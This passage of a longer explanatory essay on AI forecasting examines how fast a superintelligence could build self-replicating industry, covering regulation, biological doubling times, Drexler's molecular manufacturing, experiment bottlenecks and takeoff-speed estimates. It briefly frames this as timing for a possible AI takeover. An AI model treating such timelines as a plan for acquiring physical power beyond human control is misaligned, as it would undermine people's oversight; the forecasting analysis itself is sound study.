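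Binder's other replies are stronger. Companies usually adopt new technology slowly because they have to reorganise around it, but an AI worker could join a company much as a skilled employee does. Regulation is also hard to sustain everywhere. If one state bans robot factories, its neighbours can take the business, and a country that refuses them falls behind one that allows them. In Binder's example, two countries start with equal output, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first has twice the output of the second after two years.

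Superintelligence would weaken some human limits much more than others. Existing companies are slow to change because managers have to learn new methods and staff have to accept them. A superintelligence could avoid most of this delay by setting up new companies with no human staff, and could give each supplier exact instructions. Once an automated zone made its own steel, machines and electricity, the habits of human organisations would hardly affect it.

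Such a zone would depend on people most in its first few years. It would need land, permits and connections to the power grid, and would have to buy its first machine tools from human companies that have other customers. Greater intelligence would help the zone find willing sellers and prepare better applications, but wouldn't give it the legal right to build. Officials could still insist on inspections, and neighbours could go to court. These delays would fall in the stage that Binder already finds slowest, and his simulation doesn't include them. When he estimated faster growth with existing methods, he assumed that AI would eliminate regulatory delays.

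Governments could remove many of these obstacles, as they do in AI 2027. The conversion might then take the scenario's two years, or less with much better machines. If governments kept their usual procedures, a superintelligence that obeyed the law could spend those two years waiting for permits and for its first factories to open.

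## Biology and laboratory science: how small and fast self-copying machines could be

Factories copy themselves slowly partly because they are large and depend on many other factories. A bacterium needs little more than food and warmth, and some kinds can divide every twenty minutes. If a superintelligence could design useful machines that multiplied like living things, it might skip building a robot economy like the one in AI 2027.

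### The smallest-replicator argument

The LessWrong critic who objected to the scenario's human-sized robots was thinking of self-replicators, which are machines or organisms that make copies of themselves from inputs in their surroundings. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster than larger ones.
2. Whoever controls the fastest-multiplying machines soon has more economic and military power than anyone else.
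3. A superintelligence could design very small machines that copy themselves and also do useful work.
4. A superintelligence would therefore build the smallest useful self-replicator it could, and not a conventional factory.

Smaller machines could copy themselves faster, mostly because of geometry. If a machine shrinks to a tenth of its length, its surface area falls to a hundredth but its mass falls to a thousandth. It then has ten times as much surface for its mass, so it can take in materials ten times as fast relative to its mass. An arm a tenth as long, moving at the same speed, also finishes each motion in a tenth of the time. In theory, a machine a thousandth as long could copy itself a thousand times as fast.

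The effect is weaker in real examples. A car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in a year. A bacterium is about a billionth as long as the factory, but it can copy itself in twenty minutes, which is only about 26,000 times as fast. One reason is that atoms have a fixed size, so a tiny machine can't have proportionally smaller parts.

The second premise depends on how quickly repeated doubling adds up.

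| Doubling time | Thousandfold increase (ten doublings) | From one kilogram to a billion tonnes (40 doublings) | Something that grows about this fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 10 years | 40 years | An automated economy using present production methods |
| A month | 10 months | 3.3 years | Rats in good conditions (about six weeks) |
| A week | 10 weeks | 9 months | Binder's disposable solar power system at its fastest (nine days) |
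| A day | 10 days | 40 days | Fruit flies in ideal conditions |

A head start matters little against the faster growth rates. Suppose one country has a million tonnes of robots and factories that double every year, and another has a single tonne of replicators that double every week. The replicators would outweigh the robots and factories after about twenty weeks. But greater mass would not necessarily make the second country more powerful, since a million tonnes of yeast could not build a data centre. The second premise is true only of replicators that can do useful work, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise.

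The critic thinks that even people who rule out biology and nanotechnology should assume the smallest replicator they consider possible, which is unlikely to be a factory. Computer chips make it hard to build a very small replicator without biology or nanotechnology, a problem animals avoid by growing their own brains. In another online discussion, one participant imagined an AI with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots that build more robots from scavenged parts. The participant accepted that this group would take a long time to make its own chips, but thought a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's, which companies have optimised for cost. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns than EUV machines and are much easier to build, so they might free an AI from relying on ASML. But they are so slow that the AI might need square kilometres of them, which would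 hardly be a small replicator.

### How fast living things multiply

Larsen's doubling times range from hours to months, and the table supports Lifland's reply that the slow end would not beat AI 2027. In that scenario, robots outgrow the human economy about two years after the first superintelligence. Suppose replicators would have to reach a billion tonnes, roughly half the weight of the steel the world makes in a year, to do the same. If they doubled every month, they would need more than three years to grow from one kilogram, even if a working design existed on the day superintelligence arrived. If conventional factories made the first thousand tonnes, growth would still take 20 months.

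If a replicator doubles every week, growth from one kilogram takes nine months, so designers could spend 15 months developing it and still match AI 2027. If it doubles every day, they could spend almost 23 months. So for doubling times of a week or less, the date of the first working replicator matters more than how fast it copies itself.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar looked for the fastest-breeding animals with brains, because a replicator that rebuilds industry has to respond to instructions or its surroundings. They thought bacteria were probably too simple. At 29°C, two fruit flies could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Rats, their more cautious example, take about six weeks to double.

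Davidson and Hadshar described days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader objected that a superintelligence could at least match, and probably beat, the speed seen in biology. The reader argued that evolution did not necessarily produce the fastest possible design, and that nobody would treat a cheetah's speed or a blue whale's size as a limit on machines.

One author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, because engineers might design something that doubles faster than a fruit fly. But the author didn't accept that biology sets a minimum speed either, because a replicator must also be able to make the machines that make everything else, and fruit flies may lack the strength and intelligence for that. The true limit could therefore be faster or slower than the biological figure.

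Fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself in about a day, but they don't show that something able to make steel and chips can copy itself that fast. Humans are the only organism that has built an industrial economy, and even fast-growing human populations take almost twenty years to double. Engineers have made cars faster than cheetahs and ships larger than whales, but nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw materials at any speed.

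The objection about energy is weaker. Another reader argued that solar panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them that a solar-powered factory could double only about once a year. Binder's design for disposable panels would avoid that limit. Someone also replied that duckweed, a floating plant that lives on sunlight, can already double in a day or two.

Davidson and Hadshar also asked whether ordinary robots could, through practice, come to multiply as fast as living things before they filled the Earth. They estimated that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots, each using as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots that companies had made by 2025, or 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the robot population, a doubling time that starts at one year falls to about nine hours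 by the end. If the growth rate doubles with every five, the doubling time falls to about six days. Their most optimistic assumption gives a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests that the trend must stop at some point before then.

But the early doublings are slow, so all thirty would take about five years in the middle case and seven to eight in the cautious one. Robots that improve only through practice would reach biological speeds too late to outpace AI 2027 in its first two years. To do that, a superintelligence would need a design that multiplies quickly from the start.

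### Algae across the ocean

The AI Futures Project takes the biological comparison furthest, with its artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The timing is easy to check. Suppose that one cell weighs 100 picograms (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram) and that covering the ocean means one gram of algae per square metre. The oceans cover about 360 trillion square metres, so the algae must grow by a factor of

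(3.6 × 10^14 grams) / (10^−10 grams) = 3.6 × 10^24

This takes about 82 doublings, or 41 days at two a day. Starting with a tonne of algae would reduce the time to 14 days. The two months in AI 2027 therefore leave some time for the algae to spread from one part of the ocean to another.

Growth at that rate could not last much longer. After two full months, the algae would weigh about a hundred times as much as the oceans. But surface water in much of the open sea contains so little nitrogen and iron that growth would stall at around a gram per square metre, or soon after. Where nutrients were plentiful, the algae would run short of light after a few more doublings. Many kinds of real plankton can double about once a day, but their total mass hardly changes from year to year because animals eat them and nutrients run out.

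An economy would also need more than a layer of algae. In the AI Futures Project's example, other artificial organisms eat the algae and convert them into more useful products, which floating factories turn into rockets and more factories. The project gives no rates for these later stages. The whole system could not keep growing faster than its slowest essential stage, and the factories would probably multiply more slowly than the algae.

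### Insects that become robots

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested a way to turn fast growth into useful work. A thousand engineered insects, each weighing one milligram, would double in number every two days. After 100 days they would weigh a trillion kilograms, as much as ten billion 100-kilogram robots. The insects would then merge into larger animals through something like metamorphosis, and these animals would build ordinary mines and factories.

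One of the paper's authors doubted several steps. Metamorphosis reshapes a single insect rather than combining millions of them. Larger and more sophisticated organisms consistently take longer to reproduce, and a designer might not be able to get around this. Human workers adapt to whatever the economy needs, but instincts written into DNA might not be flexible enough. A computer chip can run any program, but nobody knows how to write instructions that a fruit fly's brain can follow.

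Another reader called it "a bit silly" to expect near-term AI to design such organisms, since that would take a superintelligent understanding of biology. This is a good objection to the plan as a route to superintelligence, but it is much weaker once superintelligence exists, because an AI that understands biology far better than any biologist would do the work. The problems with metamorphosis and control remain. Still, the author accepted that industry might skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

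### Molecular manufacturing

Eric Drexler, who later proposed the AI services model, became known for his idea of molecular manufacturing, which he described in the 1980s and 1990s. Molecules in ordinary chemistry react when they happen to collide. Drexler proposed using a tiny mechanical arm to press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond formed only there. Millions of repetitions would build a part with almost every atom in its planned place. Larger machines would join such parts into bigger ones until the product was large enough to see.

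Nobody knows how to build these machines, which would be made of stiff materials similar to diamond and could make more machines like themselves. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated that such a production system could double its own capital in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. That would be faster than any animal in the comparisons above, and the system could make a much wider range of products than a cell can.

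Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that self-copying nanorobots were impossible, for two reasons. The first, known as the "fat fingers" problem, is that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the point where the bond forms, and the arms needed to control all of them would not fit into so small a space. The second, known as the "sticky fingers" problem, is that the atoms would stick to the arms, so a machine could not always release them in the right place.

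Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already guide reactions by bringing the right molecules together in the right position, and his machines would do this mechanically. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so machines based on them could make the kinds of materials living things make, but not steel or silicon crystals. He said machines that worked without water would need a different chemistry, and he did not believe Drexler had one.

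Experiments have since weakened the claim that mechanical positioning cannot work at all. In 2003, researchers at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. But the microscope is billions of times larger than the atoms it moves, and it moves them one at a time. No one has built a molecular machine that makes other machines out of hard materials.

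Nobody yet knows whether a large enough set of such reactions could work reliably. A machine that builds a million-atom part one atom at a time needs an error rate below about one in 1.4 million to have even odds of making the part without a flaw. Ribosomes make a mistake roughly once in every few thousand steps, and cells survive because they tolerate or destroy faulty proteins. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the speed or the error rates of Drexler's machines, and it called for experiments. Nobody has yet demonstrated that such machines are possible or produced an accepted proof that they are impossible.

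The LessWrong critic expects advanced biotechnology to help build Drexler's machines, if they are possible, because cells already contain working molecular machinery that engineers can modify. But each stage of development would need its own laboratory work.

### Why experiments take time

A superintelligence could propose a thousand designs for a replicator in an afternoon, but it would have to make and test them to find out which ones worked. Development time would then be roughly the number of rounds of testing multiplied by the length of each round. Fifty rounds of two weeks each would take almost two years, even if the AI analysed every result instantly. The 15 months available in the earlier example would allow about 32 such rounds.

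One sceptic of rapid AI takeover accepted for the sake of argument that technology could remove most of the need for supply chains, but expected that developing it would take at least a year of real-world experiments. That would delay a takeover, but a year of development followed by nine months of weekly doublings would still finish before AI 2027's robot economy. The year is a minimum, however, and development could take much longer.

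People who expect faster development have suggested several ways around the delay. They affect the two parts of the calculation differently.

| Proposed solution | Fewer rounds in sequence? | Shorter rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Many automated laboratories working in parallel | Yes, if designers know in advance what to test | Only by ending waits for staff and equipment |
| Engineered organisms as instruments | Somewhat, because each test yields more data | Sometimes |
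| Simulation | Yes, where it is accurate | No |
| Using only designs that AI can simulate well | Yes, probably more than any other | No |
| Making the replicator itself small and fast | No | Yes |

AI 2027's assumptions imply that many laboratories could run in parallel, because robots as skilled as people could staff as many laboratories as the AI could equip. Suppose a design depends on fifty yes-or-no choices, and the right answer to each depends on the ones before. A laboratory that settles one choice at a time needs fifty rounds. If it can test 1,024 designs at once, it can try every combination of ten choices in each round and finish in five rounds. With a million designs at once, it can finish in three, so the second thousandfold increase in capacity saves only two rounds, compared with 45 for the first.

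The method works only if the designers can list the choices in advance. An unexpected result can raise a question nobody had thought of, as the honking cars did for Waymo's engineers, and the next round can't begin until someone notices it. Parallel work also doesn't shorten a test that is inherently slow. To find out whether a part lasts a year, engineers have to run it for a year or find a reliable way to speed up the wear.

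The critic's most unusual suggestion is to engineer organisms to serve as laboratory instruments, such as living microscopes and tiny "empirical fingers" that could sense and move objects too small for ordinary tools. They would be cheap because they could copy themselves. If they worked, they would make parallel testing cheaper and show researchers more of what happened in each test, which could make some later tests unnecessary. But developing them would also take rounds of experiments.

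Testing also gets quicker as the replicator gets smaller. Checking that a machine still works after ten generations of copying takes ten years if each generation takes a year, but ten days if each takes a day. This is one of the better points in favour of the smallest-replicator argument, because the designs that would multiply fastest are also the ones engineers could improve fastest. Faster testing only helps once there is a first working copy.

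Simulation can completely replace some rounds of experiments. Researchers have used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, to predict more than 200 million structures, which laboratories would have taken far longer to measure. But the designer of a new organism would need to know much more than the shapes of its proteins. A sceptical reader of *The Industrial Explosion* thought that simulating living things accurately would require so much understanding of biology that it could come only after superintelligence. The critic hopes that superintelligences could build quantum computers early and that these would help with some of the physics. Even so, researchers would need data to find a simulator's errors, and much of that data would come from the experiments it is meant to replace.

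A superintelligence could also choose designs that its simulators can predict accurately. It would need to understand only one useful, predictable organism or machine, not every possible one. This could remove more rounds of experiments than any other approach, because the AI would avoid the designs most likely to behave unexpectedly. However, predictable designs may be the hardest to start building. Drexler's stiff machines are easier to simulate than a living cell, but nobody can make the first one. Cells already exist and copy themselves, but they are full of interactions that researchers can't yet predict.

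A superintelligence might also learn more from each experiment. In a discussion of how quickly robots would become cheaper, one participant supposed that it would learn ten times as much as humans do from every robot built. Robots would then reach a doubling time of one month at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but after this one-time gain the rate of improvement per doubling would be the same as for humans. The other participant expected a larger effect, because understanding can replace trial and error. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, while people without physics might need a thousand failures. The first participant conceded that superintelligence might find equally large improvements in how it develops technology. However, engineers already know the mechanics of rope bridges, and an AI designing a new kind of organism would first have to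 learn how it works.

### Years of progress per calendar year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a way to compare views on how fast progress could be. She takes as a baseline the average pace of human progress over the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into each calendar year.

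In her account of the fast view, AI becomes unimaginably superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then takes AI months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries, including molecular nanotechnology. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, so progress speeds up more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many people who are not worried about AI expect no takeoff. They think automating science would speed up progress modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

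The table gives rough numbers for these views, taking "centuries" as 200 years and "a matter of years" as five. The last two columns show how long it would take to develop a useful small replicator if humans alone would need 50 or 200 years.

| View | Years of progress per calendar year | Replicator 50 human years away | Replicator 200 human years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 1.5 | 33 years | 133 years |
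| A century in a decade | 10 | 5 years | 20 years |
| Slow takeoff | 40 | 15 months | 5 years |
| Fast takeoff, 200 years of progress in six months | 400 | 6 to 7 weeks | 6 months |
| Fast takeoff, 200 years of progress in a week | 10,000 | 2 days | 1 week |

The views differ by a factor of several thousand, far more than the forecasts of how soon AI becomes superintelligent. If humans would need 50 years to develop a replicator that doubles every week, even slow takeoff would be fast enough to match AI 2027's robot economy. The most extreme fast view seems implausible for anything that requires new experiments, because two days would not be enough for one two-week round of tests, however intelligent the researcher.

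MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the second row of the table in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), though they consider much faster progress possible. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. In their cautious projection, AI increases research effort ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human researchers. This would produce only about 300 years of progress, because each discovery takes more effort than the last.

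They accept that experiments, physical labour and equipment would slow research down. To allow for this, they round the required increase up to a thousandfold and then multiply it by ten, and their cautious projection is still a thousand times larger. They expect AI to reuse old data, simulate some experiments and put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the rest. People could run more experiments under AI direction until robots took over.

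The factor of ten is a judgement, and extra thinking can't make up for a step that simply takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that the overall pace is an average across fields, so mathematics, computing and fields that rely on simulation could still supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. That is a reasonable defence of their claim, but it doesn't help much with self-replicators. A self-replicator can't work until the last of its essential parts does, so progress in mathematics won't make up for a power source that fails.

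### How hard the technologies are

Each row of the table depends on how much AI speeds up research and how long the replicator would take to develop at the human pace, both of which are unknown. Researchers have given the first far more attention. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies are to develop. It describes as quite plausible that automated research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, but expresses less confidence that enough of these AIs could produce nanotechnology within a year or two, as Cotra has predicted elsewhere.

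Epoch AI considers biological growth rates weak evidence on their own. The rates prove that some physical things can double quickly, but any estimate based on them depends on the choice of organism. This is a fair criticism of Larsen's range from amoebas to rabbits and of comparisons with car factories.

Instead of such comparisons, Epoch AI wants researchers to define one technology precisely, state what the AI can do and how many copies exist, and then estimate how long development would take. Binder's solar design is the only public example it could think of. A researcher could start with AI that matches top human experts. If a billion such AIs could develop molecular manufacturing in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they could not, a superintelligence might still succeed, and the exercise would show which additional abilities it needed.

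This kind of analysis has sometimes worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, while gunpowder rockets could not. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they worked as he had imagined. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that a list of failures might look much worse. Even the successful analyses showed only that a technology was possible, which is easier than predicting when it will arrive. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, and engineers spent much of that time building engines and finding out why they failed.
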